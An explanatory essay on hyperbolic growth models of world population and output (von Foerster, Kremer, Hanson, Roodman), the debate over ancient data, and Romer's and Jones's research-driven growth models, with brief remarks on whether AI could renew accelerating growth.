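# Hyperbolic growth, the record of research effort, and the case that AI will speed growth up

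## What is hyperbolic growth?

Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate rises with size. Each time a population or an economy on such a path doubles, it takes less time than the doubling before, and the curve that describes it reaches infinity at a finite date. The history of the world economy looks rather like this. World output, the total value of goods and services produced in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019. Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that the earliest doublings perhaps took millennia.

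Records of modern research, however, suggest that growth gets harder to sustain. In *Paul Romer*, the economist Jones (2019) reports estimates that research productivity falls by about 5% a year. Research productivity means the percentage growth in some outcome, such as the density of computer chips, divided by the research effort behind it. At that rate of decline, research effort has to rise by about 5% a year to keep growth constant.

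The two findings can both be true, but they support opposite expectations for growth this century. The difference matters more because of artificial intelligence, which Roodman considers the most plausible cause of another great speed-up.

### Growth rates, doubling times and the exponent B

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase over a short period divided by its size. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to become twice as large. If growth is steady, either number can be calculated from the other. A quantity growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, at 2% in about 35, and at 30% in under three.

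Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. It can be slow, which causes confusion because "exponential" means "very fast" in everyday speech. A village that grows by 0.1% every year is growing exponentially, though too slowly for anyone to notice.

One equation covers both kinds of growth and the slower kinds as well:

dy/dt = k·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the thing that grows, dy/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time, and k is a positive constant that sets the pace. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, which is k·y^B. The exponent B therefore measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size, and its sign settles the kind of growth:

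- **B below zero.** The growth rate falls as y rises. With B = −1 the quantity gains the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Growth may never stop, but in percentage terms it fades.
- **B equal to zero.** Size drops out of the formula, the growth rate is k forever, and growth is exponential.
- **B above zero.** The growth rate rises with size, and growth is hyperbolic. With B = 1, a doubling of size doubles the growth rate. With B = 0.5, it raises the growth rate by about 41%.

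Growth is thus exponential only when B is exactly zero, the boundary between slower and faster growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes the same equation with a single exponent r in place of 1 + B, which puts the boundary at r = 1. He also describes a narrow class of curves, outside this equation, that outgrow every exponential but never reach infinity.

Roodman illustrates what is special about B = 0 with two islands, each with a population that grows by 1% a year. Their combined population also grows by 1% a year, so exponential growth does not require the islanders to interact. Hyperbolic growth does, because the combined population has to grow faster than either island's would alone. That can only happen if the people on one island do something for the people on the other, such as letting them copy an invention.

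### Infinitely many doublings in 200 years

The case B = 1 has a short solution. The equation becomes dy/dt = k·y². Divide both sides by y² and integrate from a starting size y₀ at time zero:

1/y₀ − 1/y = k·t, and so y = y₀ / (1 − k·y₀·t)

The denominator shrinks at a steady pace and reaches zero at t = 1/(k·y₀), when y becomes infinite. This date is called the model's finite-time singularity.

Suppose the quantity starts at size 1 and grows at first by 0.5% a year. Then k·y₀ is 0.005 and the singularity falls in year 200.

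| Year | Size | Growth rate at that moment | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% a year | 100 years |
| 100 | 2 | 1% a year | 50 years |
| 150 | 4 | 2% a year | 25 years |
| 175 | 8 | 4% a year | 12.5 years |
| 187.5 | 16 | 8% a year | 6.25 years |
| 193.75 | 32 | 16% a year | 3.125 years |

The doubling times of 100, 50, 25 and so on add up to 200 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. A quantity that also starts growing at 0.5% a year but stays at that rate is only 2.7 times its original size after 200 years.

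Half of the time passes before the first doubling, and growth is slow for most of the curve. Someone who lived from year 100 to year 150 would have seen the growth rate rise from 1% to 2% and could reasonably have called it steady, so a short record is a poor guide to which kind of curve growth is following.

Other positive values of B give the same picture at a different tempo. The general solution is

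y = (y₀^(−B) − k·B·t)^(−1/B)

with the singularity at t = y₀^(−B)/(k·B). Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before it. Roodman's preferred estimate for world output is B = 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. A first doubling of 100 years would then put the singularity after about 315 years instead of 200. A smaller B postpones the date, and no positive B removes it.

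What sort of process could behave like this? Ord retells a toy example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems supply all the labour behind each doubling of computer speed. Faster computers make faster researchers, so each doubling halves the wait for the next. If the first takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the whole series is over by the end of year four. That is the table above with a faster clock. (The example leaves out the rising difficulty of each doubling, and also the factories.)

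### Where the model breaks down

No economy will produce an infinite amount of anything. Ord doubts that anyone who works on such models expects the infinity to occur; they expect the model to stop matching reality before that date. Physicists similarly treat many singularities as signs that the equation must fail there because of something the modeller left out. A 1960 fit to world population, for instance, reaches infinity in November 2026, so population had to depart from the fitted curve before then.

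The hyperbolic model leaves out the time it takes for people to adopt inventions. Roodman's plain-language essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) points out that calculus treats innovation as an endless run of infinitely small steps, each of which spreads around the globe at infinite speed. With a delay for adoption, the model no longer reaches infinity, although its numbers can still become enormous. Natural resources may be another important omission. When Roodman adds to a simulation a stock of resources that production uses up, output shoots upward and then collapses.

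The curve can still be useful up to the point where it fails. Exponential growth describes the first weeks of an epidemic very well, and it too fails once the virus runs short of people to infect. The economist Robert Solow saw a difference between the two kinds of growth. Roodman recalls him joking that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually and quite another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". The difference is real, but it concerns the last stretch of the curve. If the equation in the example above holds until year 193.75 and then fails completely, it will still have described a 32-fold increase and a rise in the growth rate from 0.5% to 16% a year. Anyone who had planned for steady growth would have been badly wrong for most of a century.

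A weakness of this defence is that the equation does not determine when growth will depart from the curve. It could just as well do so in year 150, at 2% a year, before anything dramatic has happened. A good fit to past data is not enough to predict when this will occur. We also need to know why growth sped up and whether that cause is still operating.

The shape of growth is separate from its speed. In this literature, *explosive growth* commonly means that world output rises by 30% a year or more. If growth reached 30% and stayed there, it would be explosive and exponential. An economy could also follow a hyperbola for centuries without coming near 30%; in the example, growth passes 30% only in the last three or four years.

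### Why an idea is unlike a tool

The usual explanation for the speed-up is technology, which economists measure indirectly. They start with the growth of output and subtract the part that growth in labour and capital can account for. The remainder is the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates total factor productivity by dividing an index of real output by an index of the two inputs combined. In the American private business sector in 2025, output rose by 2.6%, combined inputs by 1.7%, and total factor productivity by 0.8% (the figures are preliminary and rounded). Growth in labour and capital thus explains about two thirds of that year's output growth, and higher productivity explains the rest.

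This is a crude measure of technology, since it rises with anything that lets the same inputs produce more, including better management. Over long periods, though, it is hard to see what besides new knowledge could keep raising it.

Unlike machines, ideas are *nonrival*, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once without leaving less of it for anyone else. A drill is *rival* because only one person can use it at a time. Jones credits the economist Paul Romer with working out the consequences of this difference. As an example, Jones gives oral rehydration therapy, the discovery that water with the right proportions of salts and sugar saves children who would otherwise die of diarrhoea. Each child needs a separate glass of the solution, but the recipe, once discovered, can be used for all of them.

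In Romer's argument, a company can double its output of antibiotics by doubling its rival inputs. It builds a second laboratory exactly like the first, with the same equipment and equally good chemists. It doesn't need a second formula for the drug, because both laboratories can use the same one. If knowledge improves as well, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, which means that doubling every input, including ideas, more than doubles output.

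One more computer makes one worker more productive, so a country that wants every worker to benefit has to buy a computer for each, whereas the code for the first spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive. Output per person, and with it living standards, therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person. Patents restrict the use of ideas, and societies sometimes lose them, as Europe lost Roman concrete, but Jones does not think these limits change the essential point.

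From here it is a short way to growth that feeds on itself. A larger economy can support more people who look for new ideas. Each idea they find raises everybody's output, and the extra output supports still more searching. Roodman puts numbers on the loop with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and at first produces one unit of output per year:

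1. In the first generation people reinvest enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills would double output, and twice the technology doubles it again, so output goes from 1 to 4.
2. With four times the output, people can reinvest four times as much. Each input now rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6, which is a tripling. Output grows by a factor of 3 × 3 and goes from 4 to 36.

One further round by the same rule takes output to 1,764. If technology stays fixed at one unit while the other three inputs grow by the same rule, output goes 1, 2, 4, 8, doubling every generation, which is exponential growth. The two histories differ only because output in the first also funds new ideas. In continuous time, the first economy has B = 0.5 for output. That is close to Roodman's estimate for the real world, but he chose the toy model's numbers for easy arithmetic, so no conclusions should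 be drawn from the match.

The toy economy also relies on two assumptions that are open to challenge. The first is that labour is an *accumulable input*, one whose quantity rises when output rises, but richer societies don't always have more children. The second is that a unit of output produces as much new technology in the third generation as in the first, which the evidence on research productivity contradicts. Economists represent both issues in the ideas production function, a formula that relates new technology to research effort and existing technology. Roodman thinks the clash with the evidence is "somewhat more apparent than real", because growth in all the inputs together can outweigh the falling return on research. Whether it does depends on the sizes of the two effects.

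The case for expecting runaway growth depends on three questions. Was past growth really hyperbolic, or does it only look that way because a smooth curve was fitted to very rough data? If it was hyperbolic, does the growing effort that research requires prevent a repeat? And does AI change the answer? Higher output no longer leads to more people, but it can lead to more computers. If computers came to do the research, an economy could build researchers the way it now builds machines.

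## Did the world economy grow hyperbolically in the past?

In 1960 three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois worked out when the number of people on Earth would become infinite. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had gathered 24 estimates of world population, which covered about two thousand years. One short formula fitted them with a typical error of about 7%:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

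Here N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. That date falls in mid-November 2026, and the engineers chose Friday the 13th. In the growth equation dy/dt = k·y^(1+B), the exponent 0.99 corresponds to 1/B, so B is about 1.01. This means that the population's growth rate had risen almost exactly in proportion to its size.

They tried such a formula because people can talk to one another, so a larger population may cooperate better against nature and live better. Biologists usually assume instead that crowding slows population growth, because animals compete for food. The date also seemed less arbitrary than it sounds, because the engineers calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence available in his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

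| Start of year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | about 6.1 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion | about 8.3 billion |

World population was still above the doomsday curve in 1990, as it had been since 1960, but the curve then rose far above it. For early October 2026, five weeks before the doomsday date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, roughly 200 times the actual population.

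Under the formula, population doubles in (1 − 2^(−1/0.99))·τ years, or about half the time remaining before it becomes infinite. The doubling time is therefore about 1,020 years from the year 1, 114 years from 1800, 34 from 1960 and 13.5 from 2000. The actual population took nearly 40 years to double from its 1960 level because birth rates fell.

Before accepting that the formula described the past, we would want a cause for hyperbolic growth and a direct test of growth rates. The wrong forecast doesn't settle the question, and neither does the 7% error, because a curve with three adjustable constants can fit many rising series.

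### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied both. His model combines two old ideas. The first is the economist Thomas Malthus's view that technology limits population, because when better farming feeds more people, the population grows until everyone is as poor as before. The second is that a larger population contains more potential inventors. The derivation has four steps.

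1. Output is Y = A·p^α, where A is technology, p is population and the amount of land is fixed. Because α is below 1, income per person, A·p^(α−1), falls as more people crowd onto the same land.
2. Population grows when income is above some subsistence level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. It therefore settles at p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).
3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. If g is the research productivity of one person, technology grows at the rate g·p.
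4. By step 2, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. By step 3, that makes its growth rate g·p/(1−α).

The growth rate is proportional to p, so B = 1. If α is two thirds, a 10% improvement in technology eventually supports 33% more people at the same income. Together, those people have ideas a third faster, so the next 10% improvement takes less time.

The model applies to the world rather than to single countries because inventions spread across borders. In Kremer's example, Belgium is richer than Zaire even though it did not invent most of what it uses.

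Step 3 is a special case of the ideas production function dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β), with λ = 1 and β = 0. Kremer also works through the general case, which in this notation gives

B = λ − (1−α)·β

If ideas get harder to find and β is 1, then with α at two thirds and λ at 1, B is two thirds and growth is still hyperbolic. In a Malthusian world, the feedback from technology to population is strong enough to keep growth hyperbolic even if ideas get considerably harder to find, and B reaches zero only when β reaches 3.

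To test the prediction, Kremer took population estimates from a million years ago to 1990 and compared the growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.03. The fitted line also passed close to the origin, as the theory requires. When he estimated B from the data, four versions of the calculation gave values between 0.9 and 1.4. Kremer advises treating these estimates with caution because quite different values fit almost equally well.

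From 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, population grew on average by less than 0.00073% a year. It grew by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600.

### Five landmasses cut off by the sea

World history happened only once, which makes it hard to tell whether population growth caused inventions or merely accompanied them. In one test, Kremer gets around this by comparing regions that were isolated from each other. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. Their populations then had almost no contact until Columbus and later sailors arrived. If all the regions began with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most inventors and should have pulled ahead.

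| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density by Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 | not given |

The regions' technological ranking matches their ranking by land area. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars, while the people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. Kremer calculates that the four regions that remained inhabited would fall into this order by chance once in 24 times, and all five regions once in 120.

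The numbers fit less well than the ranking. When Kremer sets the model's one free constant to match the Old World's population density, the model predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density. That constant is also about six times as large as the one he estimated from world population over time. His possible explanations include poor population figures for 10,000 BC and differences in land quality.

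A large continent has more species of plants and animals worth domesticating as well as more people, and a ranking of five places cannot separate these advantages. The comparison supports the claim that size helps a society invent things, but it is much weaker evidence about B, since any positive effect of size on invention would produce the same order.

### Growth in phases

Historians often describe the past differently, as long stretches of steady growth divided by a few great upheavals. The economist Robin Hanson turned that description into a formula. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, later revised, modelled world output over the past two million years as a succession of exponential phases, each with its own fixed doubling time. In the version he prefers there are three of them:

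| Phase | Doubling time | Begins to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each phase grows more than a hundred times as fast as the last. A faster phase starts as a part of the economy too small to notice and grows at its own rate until it makes up most of the total. An additional constant for each change of phase sets how sharp the change is. In Hanson's fit, farming arrives abruptly, which he thinks makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. Industry arrives gradually, because it and the older economy helped each other grow.

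The average error for the phases is 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the phases somewhat, because their formula has more constants to adjust. A simpler version, which just adds the phases together, needs a fourth term with a doubling time of 58 years. Hanson finds this term hard to interpret. It seems to be needed only because growth sped up more gradually after 1700 than a jump between two phases would allow.

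His preferred version also overestimates recent growth, though by far less than the hyperbola does. In the fit, industry catches up with everything older in 2020, and the economy's growth rate at that point is the average of the two phases' rates, or about 5.5% a year. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year.

Hanson assumes that the next phase will speed growth up by about as much as earlier ones did. Three past jumps, including one from the evolution of animal brains to human hunting, then give three values for the next doubling time, ranging from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. His estimates of when that phase might begin vary more. Two of them, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he published them, and most of the others fall between 2067 and 2120. Three jumps are too few for a reliable forecast, but they do show that a history of separate phases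 is not by itself a reason to expect no further acceleration. *A note on historical economic growth* also points out that if there have been several growth modes, a still faster one might follow. Roodman adds that an endless series of ever faster phases would itself end in a singularity.

### A hyperbola with luck in it

Plagues, wars and lucky discoveries push real economies off any smooth path. Earlier studies dealt with this by drawing the curve first and treating each departure from it as an error. Roodman objects that a shock does not stay in its own decade. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, everything that depends on the wheel comes later as well, and the growth rate remains lower because the economy is smaller. His model builds the shocks into the growth process. Informally, it is

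growth rate = s·y^B + δ + ε

where y is world output, s sets the pace, δ stands for steady influences such as the wearing out of capital, and ε is a random shock that arrives at every instant. The model doesn't trace out a single history. It gives a probability for every path that output might have taken, and Roodman looks for the constants that make the actual path most likely.

His estimate of B = 0.55 comes from figures for world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and has a standard error of 0.05. Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicts from the previous observation. That is more than a good fit would produce, since a model with the right amount of randomness would put only a fifth of them there. Most steps in the record are therefore smoother than the model predicts, and the people who compiled the figures may have introduced some of that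 smoothness.

An independent look at similar data gives a higher B. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output since the start of the first century, which took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. On average, each took 55% as long as the one before, which corresponds to a B of about 0.87. The two doublings since then each took 20 years or more. The choice of start and end dates clearly changes B by more than Roodman's standard error suggests.

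When David Roodman's model is run forward from 2019, world output reaches infinity in 2047 in the median case. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that, under the model, there is a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. The model's probability that output never reaches infinity is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

That last number is only the chance that bad luck would keep an economy that obeys Roodman's equation from running away. It leaves out the chance that the economy obeys some other equation, which is surely larger. Someone who is 99% confident in the equation still has a 1% doubt, about 10⁶⁷ times the probability calculated from the model. Roodman doesn't treat the projection as a forecast to be believed as it stands. He calls it an outside view, meaning an estimate from the broad historical pattern that ignores the particulars of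 the present, and sets it beside the conventional expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

### Where the ancient numbers come from

All of these fits depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years before anyone counted them. Some records survive from after 200 BC, such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier periods, Kremer's figures rest on archaeology and anthropology, and those before 10,000 BC come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. Hanson (2000), the final version of the paper on growth phases, points out that Deevey cited no sources for his estimates and never published them in a peer-reviewed journal.

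The series for world output do not provide evidence independent of the population data. The economic historian Brad De Long, whose figures Hanson used, estimated early output from population by assuming that income per person stayed in a narrow range near subsistence. So for most of history, fitting a curve to output largely means fitting it to population again.

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines this evidence more sceptically than any earlier work. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examines newer archaeological series that economists had not analysed, and finds the best-grounded of them at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. He concludes that we know little about how fast economies grew before modern times.

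Estimates of early world population differ widely. Those reprinted in Kremer's appendix range from 133 million to 300 million for the beginning of the first century. For 4000 BC, Kremer's main source gives 7 million people and Deevey gives 86.5 million.

The disagreement over ancient populations has surprisingly little effect on the slope of the fit. Kremer repeated his test with Deevey's figures and got a slope of 0.522 instead of 0.524, although the two sources differ twelvefold for 4000 BC. He takes this as a sign that the result is robust, but it is also a sign that the ancient figures have hardly any influence on it. The test compares growth with population in billions, so the periods with billions of people determine the slope.

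The only evidence on whether growth sped up between the start of farming and 1500 is the ancient population figures. Both calculations here assume 4 million people in 10,000 BC. Kremer's main source gives 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, which implies that growth rose from about 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.061% after it. Another estimate in the same appendix, by the demographer John Durand, gives 300 million in the year 1 and 510 million in 1500, which implies that growth slowed slightly, from 0.043% a year to 0.035%.

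Kremer has two answers to worries about the data, and both have some force. First, random errors should make the data fit his theory less well. If a historian puts the population of some year too low, growth from that year onward looks too fast, so a small population seems to go with rapid growth, the opposite of what Kremer predicts. Second, the historians he mainly relied on thought of history as jumps followed by plateaus, so any guesswork of theirs would tend to hide a smooth acceleration. These answers show that errors are unlikely to have created the pattern, but they can't supply the missing information.

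### One curve or a few jumps?

Garfinkel tests the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the first farmers until the twentieth century. He finds that the evidence fits a single transition, in the centuries around the industrial revolution, at least as well. In the discussion beneath the essay, he uses population figures only up to 1700 and estimates that B lies between about −0.2 and 0.5.

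That range excludes a B of 1, the form of hyperbolic growth that von Foerster and Kremer found, in which the growth rate is proportional to size. But a comment in the same discussion, apparently by Roodman, objects that any positive B leads to a singularity, so the question is whether B is above zero. It cites his own estimate of about 0.55, which is just outside Garfinkel's range. The data before 1700 are therefore compatible with both exponential growth, for which B is zero, and hyperbolic growth with a B of 0.3 or 0.4.

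Garfinkel also has doubts about the theory. He thinks Kremer's model gives innovation too large a role in early growth, and that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its constants, β, is updated with more recent data. The model doesn't predict hyperbolic growth if β is high enough.

In the longest reply to Garfinkel's essay, the commenter accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but questions why anyone should prefer a model with two sudden jumps in the growth rate to one in which the rate drifts upward with some randomness. The jump model is no simpler, the commenter argues, and needs more constants. The view that farming and industry were distinct revolutions also rests on the same kind of historical guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts. After 1500, when the data are best, growth sped up over centuries, which a model of three periods with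 constant growth rates describes badly.

Garfinkel is not persuaded by the last point. He answers that a change from a farming to an industrial economy could easily take a few hundred years, and that growth shouldn't be expected to follow a smooth curve during the change. He adds that part of the early growth had a special cause, the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas. His case for jumps rests less on population figures than on how differently foraging, farming and industrial societies worked. Foragers who move from place to place can't accumulate much capital, and farming societies got their energy from muscle and plants and did hardly any organised research.

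The statistical evidence on a break is inconclusive as well. Kremer tested whether the relation between population and growth changed in 1800. He found no break using all his data, but could find one when he left out the years after 1960. When Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was surprisingly high relative to the model's predictions, but not extremely so, with a p-value of about 0.1 according to the comment in the forum discussion.

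More statistics on the same figures probably won't resolve this, partly because the two accounts are more similar than they look. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson concedes that the data on the forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor", and says that under his phases, growth should have accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago. A jump that takes 95,000 years is very hard to distinguish from a hyperbolic curve with only a handful of data points, some of which may be wrong by a factor of ten.

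We don't need ancient data to rule out the possibility that population always grew by 1% a year, roughly its rate in the early twentieth century. There were about 1.6 billion people in 1900. Counting backward at 1% a year gives a world of two people in the second century BC, when Rome was fighting Carthage. Growth must have been far slower for nearly all of human history, and no plausible revision of the early figures will change that.

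There is solid evidence that growth sped up enormously, and that between 1500 and the middle of the twentieth century it kept speeding up over several doublings in a row. A positive B over the whole ten thousand years is a reasonable reading, but most of the support for it comes from the last five hundred, and a precise value such as 0.55 is less certain than its small standard error suggests. The dates produced by the fits are the least reliable results. Von Foerster's was 2026, Hanson's best hyperbola gave 2004, and Roodman's median is 2047.

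For a forecast, the cause of the acceleration matters more than whether growth followed a curve or a few jumps. If the acceleration came from a one-time change from farms to factories, it gives us no reason to expect another acceleration. If it came from the loop in Kremer's model, growth should speed up for as long as extra output keeps leading to more inventors. Kremer never expected that to last forever. In the fuller version of his model, people eventually become rich enough to have fewer children.

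## Why did growth stop speeding up?

In the leading industrial countries, the Malthusian pattern ended in the late nineteenth century, when families began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the *demographic transition*. Death rates usually fall first, so population grows faster than ever for some decades before smaller families slow its growth.

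As a result, extra output no longer produced extra people. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) dates this change to about 1880 in the "frontier" economies, those with the highest incomes and the best technology. This broke the feedback loop in Kremer's model. Output could still pay for more machines, but machines alone could not keep the loop going. If the number of workers is fixed, each soon has as many machines as one person can run, and another machine adds very little.

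Growth stopped speeding up at two different dates, depending on what we measure. Growth in income per person at the frontier stopped speeding up first. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Jones puts average growth in American income per person at 2.03% a year from 1870 to 2007. The rate was 1.76% up to 1929 and 2.23% after that. It was 2.50% between 1950 and 1973, then 1.93% between 1973 and 2007. These changes are small for an economy whose income per person rose about sixteenfold. The trend is clearest in the United States, and Davidson notes that it is less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole.

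World output went on accelerating for much longer. Population in poorer countries was still growing ever faster, and many countries were catching up by adopting technology that already existed. DeLong, in *The Reality of Economic Growth*, lists world population and income per person for selected years, which imply these average growth rates:

| Period | Population | Income per person | World output |
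|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1800 | 0.3% a year | 0.1% a year | 0.4% a year |
| 1800–1900 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1900–1950 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 1950–1975 | 2.0% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| 1975–2000 | 1.6% | 2.3% | 4.0% |

World output rose by a factor of 2.6 between 1975 and 2000. With Roodman's B of 0.55, that increase should have raised the growth rate by about 70%. Instead the rate fell, and it averaged about 3.7% from 2000 to 2019.

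The demographic transition explains why population growth stopped speeding up, but not why income per person at the frontier then grew by a steady 2% a year rather than slowing down.

### Romer's constant number of researchers

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, proposed a model in which steady growth comes from research that companies do for profit. Population is constant, and so is the total amount of human capital, by which he means the skills people gain from education and training. Skilled people work either in research, where they design new products, or in making goods. The number of designs, A, measures technology, and it grows according to

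dA/dt = δ·H·A

where H is the human capital in research and δ is a constant. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ·H, so a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth.

Suppose a hundred researchers start with 1,000 designs and add 20 a year. When there are 2,000 designs, the same hundred people add 40 a year, so the number of designs grows 2% a year in both cases. The researchers are twice as productive because they have twice as many designs to learn from. A patent on a widget stops other companies from selling it, but their engineers can still study the patent and design something else. In Romer's comparison, an engineer today achieves more than an equally educated engineer of a century ago because she can use the solutions found in the hundred years since.

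In the model, better technology raises skilled people's productivity in factories and in research by the same proportion, so nobody has a reason to change jobs and H does not change.

Here B is exactly zero, and Romer acknowledged choosing this boundary case, calling unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If researchers' productivity rose more slowly than A, people would leave research for manufacturing and growth would slow. He chose the convenient case because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He also thought the equation's behaviour in the distant future hardly mattered for his purpose of finding out what makes growth faster or slower.

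In Romer's model, larger economies grow faster. If two identical, isolated economies had always been one, their growth rate would be more than twice as high, because the combined economy would have twice the human capital and put a larger fraction of it into research. Economists call this a *scale effect*. It fits long-run history fairly well. Romer points out that the total stock of human capital and the share of it in research were surely higher in his day than ever before, and that growth was also much faster than in most of the past.

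### Jones's objection

The scale effect fails within the twentieth century. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found it inconsistent with the records of industrialised countries. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. By Romer's equation, growth should also have risen fivefold, from 2% a year to about 10%, but no such rise occurred.

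Most of the increase in researchers did not come from population growth. Jones (2002) reports that the share of American workers in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to a little over 0.75%. Research effort was rising fast even though families had become smaller. The demographic transition therefore cannot be the whole reason growth stopped speeding up, and something else must have offset the increase in research effort.

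Jones's explanation is that ideas get harder to find. He kept most of Romer's model but loosened the assumption that had put it exactly on the boundary. A later group of models avoids his conclusion by spreading researchers over a growing number of products.

### The ideas production function

The loosened equation is the ideas production function:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is again the level of technology, and L is research effort, the effective number of researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ·L^λ/A^β. More research effort raises the growth rate, and more advanced technology lowers it if β is above zero.

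The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number increases progress by only 41%, perhaps because several teams are chasing the same discovery.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. In the earlier example, a hundred researchers found 20 new designs a year when there were 1,000 designs. Once there are 2,000 designs, the same researchers find 40 a year if β is 0, which is Romer's case. If β is 1, they still find 20 a year, so growth halves to 1% a year. If β is 3.1, they find fewer than five, and growth falls to 0.23% a year.

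What happens if research effort keeps growing? Call its growth rate n and the growth rate of technology g.

1. For g to stay constant, L^λ and A^β have to grow at the same rate, since g is proportional to one divided by the other.
2. L^λ grows at the rate λ·n, and A^β grows at the rate β·g.
3. Setting these equal gives g = λ·n/β.

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) puts β at about 3 for the American economy if λ is 1, using measurements from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). With β = 3.1 and research effort growing by 5.3% a year, technology grows by 5.3/3.1, or about 1.7% a year. At these rates, research effort doubles every 13 years and technology every 41, so research effort has to rise more than eightfold for technology to double.

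An economy that leaves this path tends to return to it. If technology grows faster than 1.7% a year, the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than research effort, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, research effort rises faster than difficulty, and growth speeds up. Any β above zero therefore allows steady growth, provided that research effort grows exponentially, whereas Romer's model requires β to have one specific value.

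Critics can answer that this only moves the special assumption, because now the population has to grow at a constant percentage rate. Jones thinks the assumption is more natural for population. People reproduce in proportion to their numbers, as cells do when they divide, and he sees no comparable reason why ideas should multiply this way. This is a fair point about biology, but people also decide how many children to have, and since the demographic transition they have chosen to have fewer.

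Economists call this theory *semi-endogenous growth*. Growth is endogenous because the model explains it as the result of research that people choose to do. It is only "semi-endogenous" because the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

The theory also changes what a country can expect from spending more on research. Suppose the share of people doing research doubles and stays there. In Romer's equation, growth doubles permanently. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, growth doubles at first and then falls back to its old rate, by which time technology is about 25% higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth falls back fairly quickly when β is large. Jones calculates that with β = 3, an economy growing at 2% whose long-run rate is 1% would close half of that gap in 14 years. With β = 0.2, it would take about two centuries.

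Recent work in this tradition reaches the same conclusion about the long run but suggests that the path there may not be smooth. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) adds the assumption that knowledge becomes obsolete. If finding ideas gets sufficiently harder as knowledge grows, a burst of discoveries can leave researchers unable to replace knowledge as fast as it becomes obsolete. The stock of knowledge then shrinks, discovery becomes easier, and the cycle starts again. The paper's most complicated cycles use values chosen to stress-test the theory, not estimates for any real economy.

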